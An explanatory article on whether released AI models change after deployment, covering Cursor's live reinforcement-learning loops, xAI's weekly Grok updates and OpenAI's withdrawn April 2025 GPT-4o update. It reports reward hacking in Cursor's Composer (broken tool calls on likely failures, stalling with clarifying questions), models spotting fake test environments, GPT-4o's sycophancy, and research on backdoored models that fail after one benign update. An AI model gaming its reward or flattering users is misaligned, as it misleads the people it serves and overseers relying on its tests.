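# Do deployed AI models change after release? The evidence on weight updates in production systems

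## What it means for a released model to change

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. The developer trains the model, tests it and releases it. Most descriptions treat the released model as fixed until a new version replaces it, which seems accurate for most chatbots most of the time. But some companies now retrain a product's model on what its users do and put the result into service within days or even hours. A chatbot's behaviour can change for several reasons, and only one of them involves a change to the model itself, so working out how common this retraining is requires terms that tell those reasons apart.

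### Weights, training and inference

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, or punctuation marks. To pick the next token, the model turns the text so far into numbers and runs them through a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are the weights. A large model has billions of them, and a single weight means nothing to a reader. The Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* gives -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191 as examples.

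A model's weights start out random, as the news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*, and training adjusts them step by step. In the first and largest phase, the model predicts the next token in human writing, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and moves the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A later phase usually adjusts the weights to increase a reward, which is a number that scores an output. The reward may come from human raters, a second model, or a check such as whether a piece of code runs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training, and a release is normally one checkpoint out of many.

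Inference, the use of a trained network to answer someone, reads the weights but does not change them. Denneman (2024), in *The Misconception of Self-Learning Capabilities of Large Language Models During Production*, writes that a model uses the same weights for every question. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights, although the company may keep the conversation and train a later model on it.

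Developers keep training and use apart for several reasons. A network trained only on new material tends to lose what it learned before. Researchers first saw this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. If every user's feedback changed the weights, hostile users could easily push a model into racist replies, according to Transformer. Freezing the weights also lets a company test the same model it releases. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and says that models such as Claude and GPT-4 learn nothing from their conversations with users.

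The Initiative concedes, though, that companies disclose little about how often they update their models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, and compare two copies weight by weight. The providers of Claude and GPT-5 keep their weights private, as CBS News explains in *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*, so outsiders can judge whether those models have changed only from what the providers say and how the models behave.

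### Five reasons an assistant starts to behave differently

An assistant might start greeting you by name, though you never told it your name, or start praising every idea you bring to it. A weight update is one possible cause, but four other things can look the same.

The simplest source of change in a model's replies is the context window, which is all the text the model processes to write one reply. If you pasted in an email with your signature, the window contains your name. If you sounded proud of your business plan, a flattering reply may just continue that tone. Starting a new conversation clears the window and ends the effect.

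Stored memory lasts longer. The product keeps notes in a database and copies them into the context window when needed, and retrieval does the same with documents or web pages. A commenter under the forum post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* gives the example of an agent that records its user's favourite colour in a database and can recall it at any later date without any change to its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. When the programmer Simon Willison then asked it to dress his dog in a pelican costume, the picture included a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the place where he lives. Willison (2025) writes in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* that the product seems to insert a detailed summary of earlier conversations at the start of every new one.

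That is a plausible explanation of how ChatGPT knew the name. Other users had the same experience that month. NDTV's *ChatGPT's "Creepy" Behaviour Irks Users* (2025) collects complaints from people ChatGPT had addressed by names they had never given it. Memory may not explain every case, since dev.ua's *ChatGPT addresses users by name* reports that some users said it happened with memory switched off. A product can pass account details to the model without any memory feature.

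A company can change how a released model behaves through the system prompt, the instructions it places ahead of every conversation and that users normally do not see. One added line, such as "use the customer's first name" or "be encouraging", can change the model's replies overnight. The company may not foresee all the effects. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep replies short. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models, and Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces that spring's complaints about Claude Code to three product changes: this line, a lower default for how long the model reasons, and a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made it seem forgetful. Customers who used the same models directly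 through the programming interface (API) saw no change.

Serving is everything between the weights and the user, including the hardware, the routing of requests to servers, and the rule for choosing a token from the model's probabilities. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how far serving alone can shift behaviour. A routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose, rising to 16% in the worst hour. A misconfiguration put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. Two parts of one calculation ran at different numerical precision, so they could give different answers for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped.

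Quantization means storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory and time, so the weights on the server differ from the ones that training produced. It still belongs with serving changes, because rounding the weights involves no training on new data.

When a model produces a private person's name at the right moment, retraining is a very unlikely cause, because a shared model serves millions of people with one set of weights. Rounding errors would not produce the name either. It almost certainly arrives as text, through the conversation, the memory or the system prompt. Flattery is harder to trace because any of the five causes could produce it, including a request that goes to a different model with a different manner. A weight update that rewards user approval would also be expected to make a model more flattering. The best-known case is OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose "annoying" personality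 chief executive Sam Altman promised to fix (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*). Futurism's *Mirror Mirror* notes that the flattering version arrived soon after the memory upgrade. Someone who found ChatGPT oddly intimate at the end of April 2025 could not tell from inside a chat whether the new version or the memory upgrade was responsible.

### Snapshots, aliases and a scale of change

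Programmers who build on a model can partly protect themselves from changes by requesting a pinned snapshot, a model name that the provider says will always serve the same model. An alias is a name that the provider may point at newer weights.

A model's name doesn't always show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. For Anthropic's older models, *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 as a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the latest dated version. Starting with the 4.6 generation, Anthropic dropped the dates, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a snapshot. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and it advised customers to name exact versions in production. OpenAI also uses aliases, and its *Changelog* says that requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol.

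Anthropic promises to keep the weights and configuration of a pinned snapshot fixed, but the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them may change. The promise applies to the model names that programmers put in their requests, so it doesn't cover people using a chat app, who send no such name.

With these terms, one can put the ways a released model may change on a rough scale.

1. Fixed snapshot. The weights stay as they were on the day of release, and any change in behaviour comes from one of the other four causes.
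2. Announced new version. New weights appear under a new name, and customers can see that they are getting something else.
3. Unannounced update under the same name. The weights change, the label stays, and the user hears nothing. Aliases and app menus both make this possible.
4. Continuous retraining loop. Training on recent use becomes routine and a new checkpoint goes out every few hours or days, as Cursor, the maker of a code editor, says it has done. When the model now serving users produces the behaviour that earns the reward, the method is online reinforcement learning.
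5. Weights for one user or customer. The provider usually leaves the shared model frozen and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of it. The startup Trajectory, according to Inc. Russia, connects an openly available model to a client's work applications and retrains it automatically on the feedback.
6. Weights that change within a request. In test-time training, some weights update while the model processes the input, and the change usually disappears afterwards. Transformer describes Google's Titans, a research design in which a small memory module rewrites its own weights as it reads and the main model stays frozen.

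The first four steps differ in how often the weights change and whether anyone finds out. The last two differ in who is affected and for how long, so the scale does not rank changes by risk. A change that lasts for only one reply may well matter less than an unannounced monthly update for everyone.

Some designs also fall between the steps, such as a method Google researchers published in October 2026. During a scheduled offline phase, the model moves what it picked up during use into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes the method's arrival in a product only as a possibility.

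### Why it matters whether the weights moved

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that the benchmark results, the report from people who tried to make the model misbehave, and the external sign-off that a model sometimes receives between release and retirement all refer to one specific set of weights. Methods for estimating safety before release also depend on the weights staying fixed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a candidate model writes the next reply in real conversations taken from an older model's traffic. The researchers count the misbehaviour, then measure it again after release to check the estimate. If the model changed every few hours, the second measurement would describe different weights from the first.

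Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of questioning can establish that a well-behaved model will stay well behaved after a small update. A pair of two-weight networks shows why. Suppose one network multiplies its input by 1 and then by 1 again, and another multiplies it by 10 and then by 0.1. Their outputs are identical for every input. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a training step changes each weight in proportion to the other. If the step subtracts 0.01 times the other weight from each weight, the first network ends up with weights of 0.99 and 0.99, and its output falls by about 2%. The second ends up with 9.999 and 0, so its output is zero for every input.

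The proof does the same with matrices. If part of the network computes $W_2W_1x$, replacing $W_1$ with $AW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2A^{-1}$ leaves every answer unchanged because the $A$s cancel. But the gradient still depends on $A$, and one can pick $A$ so that a single gradient step on harmless data makes the network give a chosen forbidden answer.

Bakman and colleagues trained language models that passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to harmful requests but failed after one harmless update. Because they built these models to fail, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause such failures. But they also cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on harmless data weakened safety behaviour in models that were not built to fail.

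The obvious remedy is to test the model again after each update. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing deployed language models, proposes a simple statistic for this called drift, or $D$. A tester sends the same requests to both versions and records the type of each outcome, such as an answer or a refusal. $D$ is the fraction of requests whose outcome type changed. If 12 of 1,000 requests switch from a refusal to an answer, $D$ is 0.012, and someone should read those 12 responses. $D$ does not count answers that change from right to wrong, so testers also need to check correctness separately.

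A retraining loop also changes what shapes the model. The first phase of training teaches the model to imitate human text. Reward training before release already moves it away from imitation, using raters and tests that the company chose. Once the reward depends on what users did after the deployed model acted, such as accepting its code or coming back the next day, training reinforces whatever raises that reward, and imitation is no longer the main influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose users push back when it refuses a request. Many of them have legitimate reasons, so an update that favours satisfied users would make refusals a little rarer. After thousands of conversations, the original safety test would no longer describe the model's behaviour. The Initiative judged in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not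 reached the leading models.

### What kinds of evidence there are

The evidence on whether that judgement holds varies widely in quality. Developers' accounts are the most direct, but companies choose what to publish about their training, and outsiders can rarely check it. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update is unusually detailed but covers only one incident. Recommendation systems and phone keyboards have long been trained after release, though their models are much smaller than a chatbot's and do narrower jobs. Data policies show that a company may train on conversations, but not whether the model now in service ever changes as a result. Experiments have shown that test-time training works in a laboratory, but products may not use it. Engineering measurements show what resources frequent updates require, though a company with those resources may still not make the updates.

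Outside tests can detect a change in behaviour without finding its cause. During the Claude Code complaints of 2026, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. According to InfoQ (2026), the symptoms she reported largely matched what Anthropic later admitted. The causes Anthropic found were all changes to the product around the model. A legal duty to report updates provides evidence of them only once a developer files a report that the public can read.

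## Developers' accounts of models retrained every few hours or days

The code-editor company Cursor has described retraining two of its models on how programmers used them and releasing the new weights to those programmers the same day. An account from September 2025 covers Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and one from March 2026 covers Composer, a much larger model that carries out whole programming tasks. Employees who worked on the models wrote both accounts, in enough detail to follow the method step by step.

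### Tab: learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If the model's confidence is high enough, the editor shows a suggested edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, Jackson and Kravtsov, 2025) reports over 400 million requests a day.

Wrong suggestions distract programmers, so it is best to show nothing when the code gives no clue to what the programmer will do next. A second, smaller model can hide poor suggestions. Jain reports that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, had such a filter in 2022. The filter scored each suggestion using 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor instead wanted to change Tab itself so that it would produce fewer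 poor suggestions.

That required a reward. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns -0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the probability that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

At $p = 0.4$ the expected reward is 0.30 - 0.15 = 0.15, which is above zero, so training favours showing the suggestion. At $p = 0.1$ it is 0.075 - 0.225 = -0.15, so training favours showing nothing. The break-even point is 25%, but Cursor could move it to 10% by setting the rewards to 0.9 and -0.1. The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated, because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

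To turn rewards into new weights, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. A policy gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. Here the policy is Tab, the situation $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, and the action $a$ is a particular suggestion or none. The weights are $\theta$, and $\pi(a \mid s,\theta)$ is the probability that Tab takes action $a$. If $J(\theta)$ is the average reward, the policy gradient theorem says that

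$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(s),\; a \sim \pi(a \mid s,\theta)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s,\theta)\cdot R(s,a)\big].$$

The left side is the change in the weights that would raise the average reward fastest. On the right, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ is the change that would make a particular action more probable, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for that action. The trainer multiplies the two and averages over many requests, which makes actions with a positive reward more probable and actions with a negative reward less probable. Cursor can calculate this from its logs, which record what Tab showed and whether the programmer pressed the key.

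In a toy model with a single weight $\theta$, Tab shows a suggestion with probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and the formula reduces to $q(1-q)(p-0.25)$. With $q = 0.5$, the gradient is 0.0375 when $p = 0.4$ and -0.0375 when $p = 0.1$, so training makes the first kind of suggestion more common and the second rarer. But if $q$ has already fallen to 0.01, the gradient at $p = 0.4$ is only about 0.0015, about 25 times smaller. A model that has almost stopped making a certain kind of suggestion therefore gets little evidence that users would now accept it.

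The formula averages over actions that the current model takes, but after an update the logs come from the previous model. If the new weights make Tab suggest renaming a variable where it used to suggest nothing, the logs don't show whether programmers want that suggestion. Cursor therefore has to release each new checkpoint to users before it can calculate the next update. Researchers call data from the current model on-policy. Training methods can still use data from a slightly older model, with some loss of accuracy that grows as the two models diverge.

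In September 2025, Cursor took between an hour and a half and two hours to release each checkpoint and collect the data for the next update. At 400 million requests a day, it received about 33 million in two hours. Jain calls the approach unusual and says most other providers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label examples, then release a named model every few months.

The Tab model produced by this training made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303, while rejections would fall from 700 to 487. The gain would then have come almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which the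 reward encouraged. Jain doesn't describe how Cursor made the comparison or say whether the two-hour cycle continued after the new model became the default.

### Composer: a new checkpoint every five hours

Composer is an agent that reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished a task. Cursor first trains it in simulated coding environments, where its attempts at tasks are scored. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 26 March 2026) says Cursor added training on real use because a simulated computer can be very close to a real one, but the person directing the work is much harder to simulate. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, gives a second reason in the transcript of Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*: models can sometimes detect a fake environment, behave differently there, and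 learn tricks that earn reward in it.

In each cycle, software in the editor first records how people respond to Composer's work. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, converts them into reward signals, and uses these to update all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests on the new checkpoint, including CursorBench, which Robinson (2026), in *Recursive Model Improvement*, describes as private engineering tasks drawn mostly from Cursor's own codebase. If Cursor sees no significant drop in the scores, it deploys the checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day.

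The short cycle is possible because most sessions are short, and users usually respond within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. As agents take on longer jobs, users may return only every few hours, and each response will then be about a finished piece of work. Cassano therefore expects Cursor to lengthen the cycle again, after first shortening it.

Feedback from real use is also noisier than feedback from simulation. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, whose software moves new weights to Cursor's servers, says a trainer can run one simulated task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. Because the task is the same each time, the differences in outcome come from what the model did. A real user asks once, so if the attempt fails, the model may have done badly or the task may have been very hard. Each live update therefore needs a large batch of data, and Cassano calls the process "pretty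 inefficient", with processors idle for long stretches. He adds that live training can only improve a model that is already good, since people would abandon a bad one and leave no feedback.

Cassano describes the feedback as signs that a user was happy or sad about something the model produced. He declined to answer the interviewer's question about the reward for Composer's main training run.

### Two ways the reward went wrong

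Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward without doing what the designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer's live training.

In the first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, for instance with a malformed command to read a file. Composer began to emit broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues describe these calls as deliberate, but training could produce them without any intention. Honest attempts at very hard tasks mostly earned a negative reward, so training made them less probable. Since probabilities must add up to one, other outputs had to become more probable, and broken calls never received a penalty because Cursor discarded them. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

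In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Tab's reward also lets the model avoid a penalty by doing nothing, but its designers chose the point at which acting becomes worthwhile. Because of a quirk in Composer's reward, the incentive to hold back never reversed, and without intervention the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. This was harder to fix than the first case because clarifying questions are sometimes useful, and a simple penalty would have discouraged those too. Cursor noticed the problem through its monitoring and changed the reward function, though Jackson and colleagues don't explain how. Robinson says Cursor's evaluations now include cases that test when an agent should ask and when it should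 trust a user who has already confirmed a decision.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide, because real users complain when a model cheats, so each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. They say this holds only if the reward truly captures what users want, which it didn't in either of their cases. They credit monitoring, not complaints, with catching the clarifying questions, and they don't say how they found the broken tool calls. Users may simply answer an unnecessary question rather than complain about it.

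Models also cheat in simulated training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, Composer used a leftover cache file to work out what the deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. This wastes computing time and may teach the model bad habits, but no customer receives the output, whereas in live training customers receive the broken tool calls while engineers work out what went wrong.

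### What Cursor's figures can support

Cursor ran an A/B test for Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. The share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the wait for a response) fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the length of the test or a margin of error. They also don't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points, or how many five-hour updates separated the versions.

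Chance alone probably doesn't explain the results. If users had kept 80% of edits before, a relative increase of 2.28% would raise that to about 81.8%. By a common rule of thumb, a test needs about 7,700 independent edits in each group to detect a difference of that size. A company that trains on billions of tokens per cycle should easily collect that many.

A bigger problem is that the test may have measured much the same things the training rewarded. Part of the reward came from edits, and a dissatisfied follow-up looks like one of the "sad" signals Cassano mentions. If the two overlap, an improvement shows that the training improved the measures it was based on, but it is weaker evidence that the code got better. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that people accept some suggestions because they are correct and others because fixing them is more work than accepting them. Training on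 acceptance would then favour code that is just good enough to leave alone. The share of edits that survive is a better measure than a key press, but it has the same weakness. Another commenter wanted to know whether the code passed review, whether it was still running two months later and how many incidents it caused, but those results come too late for a loop that updates every five hours.

The fall in latency is also hard to interpret. A model that writes less usually finishes sooner, and speed alone may make people less likely to complain.

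The accounts are much better evidence that the loop existed than of how much it helped. Jackson and colleagues, and Cassano in a separate interview, describe the same process in compatible detail. Dzhulgakov, who works for another company, discussed the live loop alongside Cassano and explained its technical limits. The two reward hacks are awkward for a company to publish and are the kind of failure one would expect from a real loop. Cursor had a commercial reason to advertise an advantage that rivals without its users would lack, which is a good reason to doubt the size of the benefit. But inventing the whole system would have required two firms to give the same false account.

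Users raised practical worries that the A/B figures don't address. If the weights change every few hours, the assistant may start behaving differently while a programmer is halfway through a long job, without any notice in the product. One Hacker News commenter asked whether a small group could poison the loop by repeatedly choosing a malicious software package for some niche task, until the model began to recommend it. Large batches would dilute such an attack on common tasks but protect rare ones less, because few other users would supply contrary examples. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss the possibility.

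A third objection was that if training fits the weights to today's Cursor, any later change to the editor leaves the model fitted to the old version. Cassano comes close to conceding that training does fit the weights this way. He says Cursor gives Composer a system prompt, but that training has built the right behaviour so deeply into the weights that the model would work without one.

### Whether the loop still runs

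Composer 2 succeeded Composer 1.5 in March 2026, before Cursor described the loop. In an interview recorded a couple of weeks after the launch, Cassano spoke of the live updates in the present tense, with a new version going out every few hours. This is good evidence that the loop continued after Composer 1.5.

The loop accounts for only part of Composer's training, and Dzhulgakov calls this live stage "the cherry on top." The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two main phases, further training on code and then large-scale reinforcement learning on realistic tasks. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that has 1.04 trillion parameters, or weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

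There is less evidence that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on live use. Cursor doesn't mention such training in its announcement of the model, where it credits the improvement to harder simulated tasks, 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, and a method that gives the model written hints at the point where it made a mistake. The omission is only weak evidence that Cursor had stopped training on live use, because announcements normally cover work done before launch and this training happens afterwards.

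Robinson, who works on model behaviour at Cursor, describes a slower way of using feedback to train models. Users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and leave comments. Cursor sorts the complaints by type of weakness, builds tests and training tasks around them, and uses those to train a later version. User feedback is very important to this process, but it need not change the weights of the model that users rated. A company can therefore truthfully say that it learns from its users without retraining its deployed model every few hours or days.

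He also says that Cursor runs A/B tests to see which of two checkpoints users prefer, so some customers use a checkpoint that the company is still evaluating. If both groups see the same model name, two colleagues who select the same model at the same time could be using different weights, even if Cursor never trained on their activity.

A complaint from June 2026 shows how little users can find out about whether a model has changed. In *Composer 2.5 degradation or redirect*, a post on Cursor's forum, Alex0 (2026) wrote that the model had suddenly become much worse after 20 June and suspected that Cursor was sending requests to a cheaper one. Cursor replied that its routing records showed Composer 2.5 serving the requests both before and after that date, and suggested that a long conversation or missing files might be to blame. This answers the accusation, and context is a common cause of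 such trouble. But if Cursor was retraining the model every few hours or days, "Composer 2.5" would refer to a series of checkpoints, and the routing records would look the same whichever one was in service. Cursor didn't say whether the weights had changed.

SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, completing the purchase on 14 August 2026 (Bloomberg, *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). In its notice of the sale, Cursor (2026) promised stronger and cheaper models trained on SpaceX's processors but didn't mention live training. More processors would make an inefficient loop easier to run. They would also let Cursor put its effort into larger models trained the usual way, as its first joint releases with Musk's AI company appear to be. The two companies trained Grok 4.5, released in July, on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records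 of programmers working with agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes that as preparation for a new model and doesn't mention updates after release.

Composer is still available after the sale. Cursor's *Grok 4.6* still recommends it for everyday coding, and Cursor said in July that it would release new models of Composer 2.5's size. But Cursor removed its documentation pages on Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 on 8 July, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), so the version in the published A/B test is no longer documented there. The retraining loop ran in spring 2026, and Cursor has not said in its announcements since then whether it is still running.

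The Grok 4.5 announcement is also relevant to the tests Cursor uses to decide whether to release a new checkpoint. Robinson had said that Cursor keeps its own codebase out of training so that CursorBench stays a fair test. In a footnote to the announcement, Cursor disclosed that an earlier copy of that codebase had accidentally been included in Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor couldn't determine how large the advantage was. Nothing suggests that Composer's loop had the same fault. But Cursor's engineers use its models throughout the day, and if the loop trained on their sessions, it would be learning from the code CursorBench relies on. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the loop excludes those sessions.

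### Grok 4.20 and the promise of weekly improvement

In February 2026 xAI, Musk's AI company, released a public test version of Grok 4.20 and said the model would keep improving. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog that follows Musk's companies, dates the launch to 17 February and a second version, Beta 2, to 3 March. On 18 March Musk confirmed that upgrades would continue weekly and asked users for feedback. The blog refers to a "Rapid Learning Architecture". Aigazine describes a weekly cycle of deploying, collecting, learning and validating, with A/B tests before each release.

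That sounds like Cursor's loop, but "learn" could mean several things. Engineers might read the week's complaints and rewrite the system prompt, which would leave the weights unchanged. They might instead retrain the model, either on new examples written by staff or directly on users' reactions. Only training directly on users' reactions would be online reinforcement learning, but all three would fit a weekly cycle of deploying, collecting, learning and validating. Jain and Jackson, by contrast, explained how the reward worked, what went into each update and how long a cycle took, so readers can tell which kind of change they meant.

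The release dates don't settle it either. Beta 2 arrived exactly two weeks after the launch, so either at least one weekly upgrade went out without its own version name, which would be an unannounced update of some kind, or upgrades came less often than promised. Outsiders could not easily check at the time because, as BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2* (2026) notes, developers had no programmatic access to Grok 4.20 when Beta 2 appeared. They could type questions into the app, but they could not send the same thousand requests every day and compare the answers.

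The version later offered to business customers looks more conventional. Google Cloud's catalogue entry, *Grok 4.20*, lists the reasoning version under one name, grok-4.20-reasoning, with one release date, 14 April 2026. A fixed model would normally have a single date, but the entry doesn't guarantee that the weights will stay the same.

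## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

In April 2025 OpenAI released new weights for GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew them within days because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI then published two reports on what had gone wrong, which are its most detailed account of an update. They show how the company had used ratings from users to train a general-purpose chatbot.

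### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day, according to the second of its two reports, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them when they were wrong. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that ChatGPT applauded acute psychotic episodes in one experiment.

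OpenAI monitored use of the new version over the weekend and by Sunday had decided that its behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which was quick and did not alter the weights. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

Someone who used ChatGPT throughout could therefore have encountered three configurations in under a week, all called GPT-4o: the new weights, the new weights with corrective instructions, and the old weights again. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

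OpenAI had released new weights under the GPT-4o name several times before. It says it had made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT since its launch in May 2024, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. Each involved new post-training, the training that follows the initial phase of learning to predict human text. The count matches OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which list GPT-4o updates in August, September and November 2024 and in January and March 2025, all before the April update.

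### How thumbs data can weaken another reward

OpenAI's post-training has two main steps. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on good answers written by people or by existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, reward signals score the model's answers on criteria such as correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts towards the total score.

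The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. It has not disclosed what the primary signal measures or how much any signal counted.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. One possible reply points out the flaw, and another praises the plan. Let $P$ be a reply's score on the main reward, $U$ its score on the thumbs reward, and $\lambda$ the share of the total that the thumbs reward makes up:

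$$R = (1-\lambda)P + \lambda U.$$

The honest reply scores $P = 0.8$ and $U = 0.5$. The flattering reply scores $P = 0.5$ and $U = 0.9$.

| Share of the thumbs reward | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The honest reply's lead is $0.3 - 0.7\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the thumbs reward's share of the total reward, so the flattering reply scores higher once that share exceeds about 43%. At a 30% share, the honest reply still scores higher, but its lead has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.09, so training pushes against flattery much less strongly.

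Suppose another change to the training gives the warmer, flattering reply an extra 0.10. That change alone leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.20, but together with a thumbs reward at 30%, it puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.01. OpenAI describes something similar. The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company thinks the combination may have led the model to favor flattering replies.

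The example leaves out a step. Users haven't rated the new answers a model writes during training, so developers normally train a second model to predict whether users would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI doesn't describe how it handled this step.

It is also unclear how new thumbs data was as a reward signal. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that this seemed to be its first use as a reward, since OpenAI had been collecting it for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first report describes thumbs data as part of how the company normally teaches its models. Both can be true if earlier updates used the data differently, for instance to choose which conversations to train on.

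### Why the checks let the update through

Before release, OpenAI ran the new version through the same kinds of checks as earlier updates. The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

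Experienced staff also spent time talking to the new version, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said it felt slightly off, mostly because its tone and style had changed. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

OpenAI's safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking dangerous instructions. A model that tells a well-meaning person that a bad idea is brilliant can pass all of these tests. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, but it mostly used its tests for deception and false statements to track progress, and they couldn't block a launch. It had outside testers try to provoke bad behaviour only in its most advanced models and risky new products, so an update it expected to be subtle probably didn't qualify.

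The last check was an A/B test on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. OpenAI judged the test by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The training had rewarded thumbs ratings too, so the test had the same weakness as Cursor's. Agreeing with people to earn their approval would have registered as an improvement. A short test would also miss people who enjoy praise at first and later find that they can't trust it. In its first report, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

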